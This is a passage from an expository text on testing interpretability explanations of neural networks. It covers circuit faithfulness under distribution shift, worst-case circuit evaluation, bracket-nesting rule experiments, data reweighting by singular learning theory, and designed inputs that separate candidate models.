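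Strings nested more deeply than those in training were a true change of distribution, and the network's accuracy on them fell to about 75%. An eight-dimensional SVD version underestimated that accuracy, failing in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the network got right. One-hot attention matched the network closely on every other test, but here it slightly overestimated the network's accuracy. At these depths the real head sometimes gave the right bracket the most weight but still gave the others enough to make the answer wrong.

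Fitting the simplification on more varied data might help, for example by giving deeper brackets their own clusters. But even in varied data, an important feature can account for little variance. Friedman and colleagues compare this with research on the retina, where experiments with simple bars and grids could never have revealed that some neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

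They also tested larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same where the original network was right. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java did not visibly change agreement, perhaps because the surrounding code also indicates which bracket comes next.

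The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seemed to copy earlier text, which requires precise matching. These networks were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might have larger effects.

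### The worst inputs for three published circuits

An average can hide large failures even when the inputs come from the original task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The first circuit performs IOI, the name-choosing task, in GPT-2 small. The second, in the same model, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the next number should be above 94. The third, the docstring circuit, is in a four-layer model and names the next parameter to describe in a Python function's documentation.

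Each test used resampling, so everything outside the circuit took its values from a second prompt, the patch prompt. For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 main prompts and 1,000 patch prompts and ran all one million pairs. They measured the difference between the model's and the circuit's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w)), summed over possible next words w,

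where p(w) is the model's probability for the word and q(w) is the circuit's. If the model is certain of one word, D is simply −ln q for that word.

Researchers originally tested these circuits with closely matched prompts. In IOI, for example, the patch prompt kept the main prompt's place and object and changed only the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the circuits on both matched and freely mixed pairs of prompts.

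| Task | Mean D, matched | Largest D, matched | Mean D, mixed | Largest D, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

If the model is certain of a name, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that name a probability of 55%. At 8.83, the probability is about 0.015%. Some of the prompts on which the circuit matched the model worst looked ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob had fun at a house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model's top answer was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob".

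The greater-than circuit held up best. Even in its ten worst mixed pairs, its top answer matched the model's. The divergences there were large because a year ending in 94 leaves few valid answers, while a patch prompt with a year ending in 01 allows nearly all of them.

Among the docstring failures, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs used the same patch prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then gave "file" as its top answer for seven different functions, none of which had that parameter. Some part of the model outside the circuit must therefore strongly affect the answer.

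For IOI, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are usually dormant but become active when the prompt mentions a romantic object. Six of the ten worst mixed pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. But the other four involved a basketball, and the researchers left the mechanism to future work, so this is only a guess.

Random sampling can put a limit on such failures, but only for the distribution the samples come from. By their calculation, 1,282 independent pairs are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a value that the divergence exceeds in at most 5% of cases. The IOI prompts had only eight possible objects, so this limit would not cover prompts with any other object.

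### Is the worst case a fair test?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that a test can be too harsh if an opponent can choose which components to ablate on each input. Suppose 100 unused components each add noise to the output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1, so that together they cancel out. An opponent who ablates only the negative ones shifts the output by 5. The paper instead looks for ablations that change the output on many inputs at once.

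By that standard, the docstring failures are serious, since one patch prompt disrupted the circuit on seven functions. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also sampled their patch prompts at random rather than tailoring them to each input. Their mixed pairs are harsher than the original tests, but the place and the object play no role in the published account of the IOI circuit, so changing them should not matter.

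### What later studies found

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four IOI circuits by replacing everything else in the model with its average. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The test allowed only two answers, so the circuits gave the correct name on the other 58.3% to 88.6% of the prompts that the model got wrong.

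Ordinary scores barely drop when a circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors, because the model seldom makes any. One test set had 225 errors in 26,000 prompts. The original hand-built circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers and 15.2% of its errors. At those rates, a circuit would agree with the model on 98.8% of such a set.

Part of the gap may arise because errors tend to occur when the two names have nearly equal scores, so a small change can reverse the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the errors with correct answers where the scores were just as close. The gap shrank on some other tasks, but it remained for every IOI circuit. Adding 63 combinations of attention head and word position to the hand-built circuit closed much of the gap, which shows that the original circuit had left out parts that influence the model's answers. The share of errors it reproduced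 rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

Changing the form of a task can cause larger failures. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested circuits on prompts that listed objects and their boxes and then asked what was in one of the boxes. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In 86 of the 136 pairs of task variants, only one of the two circuits worked on both variants. How widely an explanation applies can therefore depend on the inputs used to find it.

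### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

Perhaps explanations fail on new inputs because discovery methods pick up quirks of the examples they use. To address this, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each example with probability p, run any existing discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component in the final circuit only if the runs show, with high confidence, that the method would select it in more than a fraction τ of such subsets.

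The result comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, each component's place in the circuit would survive any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For image networks, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6 give r = 1, so the guarantee covers one change to a set of 50 images. For GPT-2 small, with τ = 0.95 and p = 0.99, it covers up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. At that deletion rate each run sees one prompt on average, which leaves little room for any particular prompt to affect the circuit.

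The guarantee concerns only the examples used to find the circuit, not new inputs. It also does not require the circuit to match the network. A search that ignored its examples and always returned the same useless circuit would satisfy the guarantee for every r.

Anani and colleagues used ordinary photographs to find circuits for 100 object classes in the image classifier ResNet-101. They then tested the circuits on other image sets, including ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that fool standard classifiers. They also tested GPT-2 small on IOI prompts with added distractions. The last column below applies the inequality from the start of this section to their accuracies.

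| Test | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Minimum disagreement, certified circuit and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 17% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 87% |
| Objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% | 93% | 73% |
| IOI with distractions | 79% | 85% | 91% | 12% |

Anani and colleagues take the high accuracies as evidence that their circuits capture the intended concept and generalise. But the circuits explain the network poorly on ImageNet-A, because they get nearly all of the images right while the network gets nearly all of them wrong.

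The accuracies also overstate how well the image circuits recognise objects. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%.

The circuit for digital watches shows how improving a classifier can conflict with explaining it. Certification removed neurons that respond to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. If the network uses wrists to recognise watches, leaving those neurons out may make the circuit a better watch detector, but the circuit no longer explains why the network fails on a watch lying on a table.

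Certification makes circuits less dependent on the choice of examples. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search on the shifted images, certified circuits generally changed less than ordinary ones. The gains in accuracy varied with the type of network and were at most about two percentage points for an image transformer. None of these results shows that certified circuits better predict what the network will do on new inputs.

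### Predicting whether the network will fail

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, use circuits to predict the other kind of failure, where the network stops doing its task. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution.) They propose that a network that recognises dogs in both photographs and cartoons should use a similar circuit for both, and a different one for horses.

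They find a circuit for each class in each style of image and compute the similarity S_ij between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. The Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is

CAS = (average of S_ii) − (average of S_ij for i ≠ j).

If circuits for the same class have an average similarity of 0.7 across styles, and circuits for different classes 0.2, the score is 0.5.

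Banerjee and colleagues used CAS to score 48 image networks, each trained on three of four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The networks' ranking by CAS correlated at 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the fourth style. For a much simpler predictor, accuracy on held-out images in the familiar styles, the correlation was 0.73. On two larger collections of images, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79 for CAS, and 0.68 and 0.62 for the simpler predictor.

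Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking by CAS converges as the number of styles M grows. The chance of putting two networks in the wrong order is at most σ²/(M·m²), where m is the average gap between their scores and σ² is the variance of that gap across styles. But M was only three to five in the experiments, and the proof doesn't cover the link between CAS and accuracy, which they assumed and checked only in experiments.

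CAS can therefore indicate that a network may fail in a new setting, if images in several styles are available. It is only indirect evidence of whether an explanation will hold there. If a network uses similar circuits for dogs in photographs and in cartoons, an explanation based on photographs is more likely to apply to cartoons, but someone would still have to check this by comparing the explanation's predictions with the network's outputs on cartoons.

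Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more direct test. Researchers would change the inputs in a controlled way that preserves the proposed mechanism but breaks the shortcuts that could imitate it, and they would state in advance when the network should succeed and when it should fail.

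## What happens when the inputs that separate two rules are known?

The bracket experiment of Li and colleagues offers close to ideal conditions for telling two explanations apart. They tested networks on 1,000 of the strings they had withheld from training, which have equal counts but bad nesting. A network that follows NESTED would reject all 1,000, and one that follows EQUAL-COUNT would accept them all. A network's rejection rate, the share of these strings it rejects, therefore shows which rule it is closer to.

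They trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, pairing each of five sets of random starting weights with each of three orderings of the data. All 270 networks labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly.

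### Which rule the networks learned

| Layers | Networks | Rejected none of the 1,000 | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Depth had the most effect on which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned NESTED, while two-layer networks tended to learn it and three-layer networks varied widely. The number of heads had no significant effect. Weight decay made networks with the same settings behave more alike, but it favoured EQUAL-COUNT in networks with one or three layers and NESTED in those with two. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, which rule is simpler depends on the network.

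The rejection rate also depended heavily on chance. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move it by more than 90 percentage points, while accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed.

The rejection rates have two peaks, one near 0% and a smaller one near 90%, and Li and colleagues conclude that networks fall into distinct groups by rule rather than along a continuum. But only three of the 270 networks rejected all 1,000 strings, and close to half had rates well away from both extremes. A network that rejects 70% of the strings contradicts NESTED on 300 of them and EQUAL-COUNT on the other 700, so neither rule describes it exactly.

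### A third rule

Among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 rejected about 55% of the withheld strings. These 18 networks gave nearly identical answers on individual strings, so they were not guessing at random. They accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one and rejected it otherwise, a rule Li and colleagues call FIRST-SYMBOL.

The 55% comes from the mix of test strings. Of the 184,756 strings of length 20 with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, half (92,378) begin with a closing bracket and so cannot be correctly nested. These are 55% of the 167,960 badly nested strings.

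The networks did not use FIRST-SYMBOL alone on familiar strings. That rule accepts every properly nested string but also half of the training strings with unequal counts, so its accuracy on the training strings would be only 75%. Li and colleagues suspect that FIRST-SYMBOL comes from a vestigial circuit, which helped early in training and which the network later learned to override only on familiar strings. In support of this, many one-layer networks that ended up with EQUAL-COUNT seem to have passed through a FIRST-SYMBOL stage. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay, which may prune unused circuits, ended up with EQUAL-COUNT.

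The same behaviour can be described by a single rule that accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. This rule labels every training string correctly and matches FIRST-SYMBOL on every withheld one. The network's output on any string therefore can't show whether it applies this one rule everywhere or overrides an earlier rule on familiar strings. Distinguishing the two would require evidence from inside the network.

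A test designed to separate two rules can thus reveal a third, but only if its inputs are varied enough. If all 1,000 strings had begun with a closing bracket, these 18 networks would have rejected every one and appeared to follow NESTED. If all had begun with an opening bracket, they would have appeared to follow EQUAL-COUNT. Li and colleagues found the third rule by comparing answers to individual strings; the average score alone would not have revealed it.

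### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

Li and colleagues then asked whether they could predict a network's rule without running it on any withheld string. They looked at how each attention head distributed its attention over the brackets at the end of a familiar string, where the network gives its answer.

NESTED depends on whether closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones. A position j is a violation if o(j) < c(j). A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates the two kinds of position, so that every violation gets more attention than every other position, or every violation gets less. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds. Nearly all hierarchical heads were of two types:

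- A violation-detecting head consistently gives more attention to violations.
- A sign-matching head gives more attention to violations if the last position is a violation, and more to the other positions if it is not.

In `())(((`, only the third position is a violation. A violation-detecting head gives it more attention than any other position, and a sign-matching head gives it less. In `())())`, the third, fifth and sixth positions are violations. Because the string ends on a violation, both types of head give those three positions more attention than the rest.

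EQUAL-COUNT does not need this information, so Li and colleagues expected hierarchical heads to be a sign of NESTED. They tested this on the 180 networks with two or three layers, counting a network as NESTED if its rejection rate was above 50%. Of the networks with at least one hierarchical head, 96% were NESTED, but only 68% of the NESTED networks had such a head.

The 96% could be misleading if most of these networks were NESTED anyway, as two-layer networks usually were, so Li and colleagues also compared networks with the same depth and weight decay. In every group with rejection rates both above and below 50%, the median network without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one. Hierarchical heads therefore help predict a network's behavior even among networks with the same training settings.

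A description of what a head does can fail on new inputs even when the head's presence correctly predicts the network's answers. Only 77% of heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings remained so on withheld ones. All withheld strings have equal counts, so none ends on a violation, and a sign-matching head should give violations less attention. However, a quarter of the sign-matching heads consistently gave them more.

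### Removing the attention patterns

If these heads check nesting, disabling them should make a network accept more badly nested strings. Li and colleagues replaced the attention pattern of every head in a network with equal weights on all available positions.

The effect depended on the type of head, as classified by its behaviour on the withheld strings. In networks with violation-detecting heads, the rejection rate fell, so attention seems to support NESTED in those networks. In networks with sign-matching heads, the rate rose, so these heads seem to have worked against NESTED even though they were correlated with it. This ablation changes every head at once, so it cannot by itself show which head was responsible, but flattening one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

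The contrast did not hold when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as ablating either type then tended to lower the rejection rate. This may be partly because some heads behaved differently on the two sets of strings.

On familiar strings, flattening all attention reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. The effects on familiar and withheld strings had a correlation of 0.24, so a small effect on familiar strings was weak evidence of a small effect on withheld ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere. Even without backup circuits, the choice of training strings would hide some damage, because an ablation that turned a perfect NESTED network into a perfect EQUAL-COUNT network would not change its answer to any familiar string.

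Li and colleagues take an instrumentalist view of explanation, concluding that an internal pattern can be useful for prediction even if the network does not rely on it. By contrast, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that features with a distinctive causal role were the most reliable predictors across tasks including symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and following instructions.

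Huang and colleagues predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole network followed. A head that merely develops alongside a rule can be a sign of that rule, but researchers need many networks with known rules to discover the correlation.

### The same test in English

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers of about 19 million weights each. These networks learned to turn English statements into questions. For example, the question formed from "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" starts with "Does". A network could get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). All the training questions fit both rules. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule starts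 the question with "Doesn't" and the hierarchical rule correctly starts it with "Does".

This time, the sign was a head in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences, just before the question began. Of the networks with such a head, 76% followed the hierarchical rule, and 85% of the networks that followed the rule had one. With 59 networks having the head, these percentages give the following counts:

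| | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

Predicting each network's rule from the head would be correct for 57 of the 79 networks (72%), compared with 53 (67%) for predicting the hierarchical rule every time. The association between the head and the rule is statistically significant, but using the head makes the predictions only slightly more accurate.

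The sign is weaker here partly because the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every familiar sentence, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test. The bracket strings were more informative because many of the familiar ones with unequal counts contain violations, and a head's attention to those positions shows whether it tracks nesting.

Ablating these heads changed the average score on the separating sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences at 100%. The paper's introduction describes the heads as implementing the hierarchical rule, but these results do not support that.

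The networks followed a training procedure from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which studied what makes a network learn one rule rather than the other. Alongside the questions, some of the networks in that study had to copy statements, which could contain a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In each group trained without copied statements of this kind, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements had this form, the networks strongly favoured that rule. The training questions were the same in every group and fitted both rules.

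Qin and colleagues also tracked the networks during training. Those that behaved stably on the separating sentences ended at either 0% or 100%, but others swung between the rules while their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed constant, so the rule such a network appears to follow can depend on when training stops. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 80 networks per setting on the same task to study how the two-peaked distribution of results changes with model size and training data.

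### Changing the rule through the training data

The most direct way to make a network learn one rule is to include training inputs that separate that rule from the others. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) added 10,000 questions that fit only the linear rule to 100,000 ambiguous ones. Within a few thousand training steps, the network's score for the hierarchical rule settled at 0%.

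In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead changed whether networks learned EQUAL-COUNT or NESTED, using only strings that the two rules label identically. Their method, also called patterning, draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same outputs.

The theory compares two solutions, A and B, by how probable each would be in Bayesian learning from n examples. Leaving out smaller terms,

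ln(odds of A over B) ≈ n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·ln n,

where L is a solution's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The local learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to work. Take all nearby weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's. Halving ε shrinks the volume of this region to 2^(−λ) of its former size, so a larger λ means that the solution tolerates less variation.

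If both rules fit the data perfectly, the first term is zero and the rule with the smaller λ is more probable. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5 in λ, the odds in its favour are 100 to 1. It is still a hypothesis that ordinary training, which is not Bayesian, favours the same solutions.

Since λ depends on the training data, changing the mix of strings can change which rule has the advantage. For each string x, Wang and Murfet estimated a susceptibility, which measures how λ would change if x had slightly more weight in training:

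χ_x = −Cov(φ, ℓ_x − L).

Here ℓ_x is the loss on string x, L is the average loss, and φ is how far L rises above its value for the trained network. The covariance is over many slightly altered copies of that network. Under simplifying assumptions, the best way to promote NESTED is to give each string extra weight in proportion to its susceptibility in EQUAL-COUNT networks minus its susceptibility in NESTED networks.

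Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 training strings in 30 of the networks from Li and colleagues. They then compared the three networks closest to NESTED with the three closest to EQUAL-COUNT. The strings with the largest differences suggested two recipes:

- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `()()))`. They should raise λ for NESTED and so favour EQUAL-COUNT.
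- "Almost equal" strings have counts that differ by two and spend at least as many positions with closing brackets ahead as with opening brackets ahead, as in `)())()`. They should raise λ for EQUAL-COUNT and so favour NESTED.

Both rules reject all of these strings. Wang and Murfet put many more of them into the training data in place of other rejected strings, and trained 100 new networks on each version.

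| Training data | Average rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned EQUAL-COUNT. This might surprise someone choosing examples by intuition, since near misses seem like a good way to teach nesting. The other change also had the intended effect, but a weaker one. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how common each type already was. In 100,000 random strings, about 500 are "almost nested" and 3,700 are "almost equal".

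The theory explains the second result less well. The "almost equal" strings should have raised λ for EQUAL-COUNT networks, but λ fell in every network, and most in those closest to NESTED. This still gave NESTED a relative advantage, though not in the way intended. The calculation assumes very small changes to the data, and these changes were large.

These results show that the rule a network learns can depend on how often it is trained on strings where the rules agree. Two rules that fit the training data equally well therefore need not be equally likely to be learned.

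### When the rivals are not known in advance

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, which fits much of their training data because people often prefer those answers too.

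The researchers had no exact rules to compare, so they used RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a good answer with a worse one and rewrites each in more and less elaborate styles. The good answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, and the worse answer does in Hard pairs. Judging by content and judging by style therefore lead to the same choice on Easy pairs and opposite choices on Hard ones. The researchers reweighted the existing training data to raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, then retrained the reward model.

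| Questions | Easy, before | Hard, before | Easy, after | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6% | 42.4% | 73.6% | 56.6% |
| Chat | 90.5% | 29.9% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 29.1% | 73.2% | 29.4% |
| Safety questions that deserve an answer | 96.3% | 74.9% | 52.2% | 89.1% |

Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 percentage points, but the changes varied by subject. On chat, the new model did about equally well on Easy and Hard pairs, as a model that ignored style would. On code, the preference for elaborate answers did not change. On safety questions it reversed, so the new model did much better when the good answer was the plainer one. Wang and colleagues traced much of the reversal to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation. The reversal would not have been visible in the overall score, just as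 FIRST-SYMBOL was not visible in the average rejection rate.

For most behaviours of language models, no benchmark separates the possible causes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used an AI system to find unexpected behaviours, such as coding mistakes, and to investigate each with 5 to 15 experiments. Each experiment measured how often the behaviour occurred after an edit to the prompt. If misleading parameter names caused a coding mistake, for example, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

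They then asked other AI systems to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. Systems with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those that saw only the transcript. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never whether one caused the other.

Li and colleagues could predict behaviour from activations because they had written down two rules, knew what kind of attention one of them might need, and had hundreds of networks in which to check the connection. A researcher studying an ordinary language model usually has one network and no complete list of candidate rules. Without that list, the researcher has no disagreement set from which to draw test inputs, and has to propose explanations while also looking for inputs that separate them.

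## How are discriminating inputs chosen, and what can they rule out?

An experimenter who has a list of candidate algorithms can shorten it by elimination:

1. Find an input on which at least two of the remaining candidates disagree.
2. Run the network on it.
3. Discard every candidate whose output differs from the network's.
4. Repeat until no two remaining candidates disagree on any input.

Suppose there are m candidates and every pair disagrees on some input. Testing the network on an input where two candidates disagree rules out at least one of them, so m − 1 tests are always enough. All m − 1 may be needed if, for example, one candidate rejects every string and each of the others accepts one different string. If the network rejects everything, each test then removes only one candidate. The ideal test is an input that half of the remaining candidates accept and half reject. If every test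 halves the list, about log₂ m tests are enough, so 1,000 candidates take 10 tests instead of 999.

For short strings, a computer can find the disagreements by trying every input. When there are too many inputs for that, the experimenter can sample them at random, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did with pairs of prompts. If the candidates' outputs change smoothly with the input, the experimenter can also start from any input and adjust it step by step to increase the disagreement.

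The procedure assumes that one candidate on the list is right. When outputs are yes or no, elimination can't reveal that this assumption is false, because the candidates disagree on each test input and at least one always matches the network's answer. Suppose the list contains only EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, and the network rejects 70% of badly nested strings. A single test will eliminate one candidate, and which one depends on the string. The experimenter therefore needs to keep testing the last survivor. Numerical outputs are more informative because the network's output can differ from every candidate's at once, but the experimenter then has to decide how close an output must be to count as a match.

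### How many rules survive a finite number of tests

Without a restricted list, tests exclude very little. A yes-or-no function of n bits gives one of two answers on each of 2ⁿ inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. Each test on a new input fixes one answer. After T tests,

2^(2ⁿ − T)

functions still fit. For n = 10 and T = 100, that is 2^(1,024 − 100) = 2^924. On any untested input, exactly half of these functions answer yes. If all of them counted equally as candidates, 100 tests would give no information about the 101st answer.

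With ten-bit inputs, an experimenter could run all 1,024 of them. But there are about 1.1 trillion bracket strings of length 40, and nobody could run a language model on every possible prompt. Finite tests can therefore decide only between algorithms on a restricted list, and the experimenter has to justify that restriction. They might argue that training favours some algorithms over others, or that a network with few layers cannot carry out certain procedures. These are further claims about the network, and they could be wrong.

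Random tests can still support a single candidate without a list of rivals, if the experimenter chooses the candidate beforehand. If it disagreed with the network on more than a share ε of some distribution, its chance of matching the network on T random inputs from that distribution would be below (1 − ε)^T. For T = 100 and ε = 3%, this is just under 5%, so 100 matches in a row are good evidence that the candidate agrees with the network on at least 97% of that distribution. The same matches would not support a rule picked after seeing the 100 answers, because 2^924 functions would have passed. The evidence also applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from.

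### Images designed to divide two models

Vision scientists use the same approach with the roles changed: neural networks are the candidates, and people are the system under test. Many image classifiers agree with people on nearly all ordinary images, so those images give little indication of which classifier best describes human vision. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, therefore created images on which two classifiers disagree. To make an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they maximised the score

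c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to the presence of a 7. If A assigns 0.90 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B assigns 0.80 to a 3 and 0.10 to a 7, the four numbers are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so the score is 0.80. Taking the smallest number ensures that a high score requires both models to be confident and opposed. The search started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the score. An image counted as controversial if it reached 0.75.

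The first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digit recognition. It used 720 designed images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of models, and 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image, and the researchers correlated these ratings with each model's probabilities. The correlation was highest for a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the image. Most of the others learn only to map images to labels.

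However, even the winner was not a correct model of human vision, because all nine models predicted a person's ratings significantly less well than the average of other people's ratings did. The winner was also worse on ordinary digits than the models that learn only labels. Images generated to make two of those label-only models disagree usually looked meaningless to people, which counts against both models.

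A second experiment used seven models that classify small colour photographs. Thirty people saw 420 designed images and 60 ordinary ones, and another 30 saw a new batch, with almost identical results. A model that combines labelling with learning what images look like did best overall, but it again matched people less well than they matched each other. A different model did best on the ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues point out that the true model would have come first on both kinds of image.

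### When ordinary test images cannot separate the models

A later study, *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022), tested whether designed inputs distinguish between models better than more conventional ones. It compared six models of how different two faces look to people. The models had the same architecture but differed in their training. The training tasks included recognising objects, identifying faces, compressing and reconstructing faces, and inverse rendering (recovering the settings that a graphics program used to draw a face).

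Three groups of 30 people each saw a different set of 144 computer-generated faces, arranged in 72 pairs. They placed the pairs, six at a time, on a scale from identical to maximally different. One set was random. Another was systematic, with differences spread evenly from none to the largest possible. For the remaining set, the researchers adjusted the faces to maximise

U = Σ p(m) · f(fit of m − fit of its best rival), summed over the models m.

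Here p(m) is the prior probability that model m is the best one, and both fits are measured against judgements simulated from m. The function f(x) = −e^(−10x) heavily penalises cases where a rival fits those judgements better than m does. The design treats each model in turn as the true one and looks for faces that would distinguish it from its rivals.

On the random and systematic sets, no model was significantly better than all the others. People's judgements of the systematic pairs were highly consistent, and all six models came close to the best possible score, so any of them could have looked successful if tested alone. On the designed set, the inverse-rendering network was significantly better than each of the other five. A second designed set gave the same result.

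The winning model had an advantage because it had learned to invert the same program that drew the test faces. Golan and colleagues also caution that a score on designed faces is useful for comparing models but doesn't measure how good a model is in absolute terms.

These methods are easier to apply when the system under test is a network. It can be run on millions of inputs, and it gives the same output for the same input unless randomness is added deliberately, so any mismatch is an error in the candidate. But a hand-written candidate's outputs may not change smoothly with the input, which would rule out the pixel-by-pixel style of search.

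### Linear regression from examples in a prompt

Researchers have compared candidate algorithms in detail on one simple task. The prompt contains examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each x is a list of numbers and y = w·x for a hidden list of weights w. The network has to predict y for a new x. Because w changes from prompt to prompt while the network's own weights stay fixed, the network has to get information about w from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

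*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reported that transformers trained on this task performed about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. When each x has 20 numbers, least squares has no error after 20 examples, while the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Similar accuracy doesn't show that the transformer uses least squares. Let the rows of a matrix X be the example inputs, let y be the list of their labels, and let S = XᵀX. The main candidates are:

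- **Least squares** chooses the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples, or the shortest such w if there are several.
- **Ridge regression** adds a penalty on large weights, which gives w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.
- **Gradient descent** starts at w = 0 and repeatedly replaces w with w − η(Sw − Xᵀy), where η is the step size.
- **Iterative Newton** improves an estimate M of the inverse of S by replacing it with 2M − MSM, and then computes w = MXᵀy.

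Gradient descent and iterative Newton both reach the least-squares answer if they run long enough from suitable starting values, so their final outputs cannot distinguish them. Prompts with too few examples to determine the weights do distinguish some of the other candidates. Suppose the only example is x = (1, 1) with y = 2, and the new input is (1, 0). Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example, but different choices give different predictions for the new input.

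| Candidate | w | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| One step of gradient descent, η = 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) used such prompts to compare transformers with these and other methods. Each x had eight numbers, so prompts with fewer than eight examples did not determine a unique answer. A 16-layer transformer's predictions stayed close to those of least squares for almost any number of examples, with a squared difference below 0.01.

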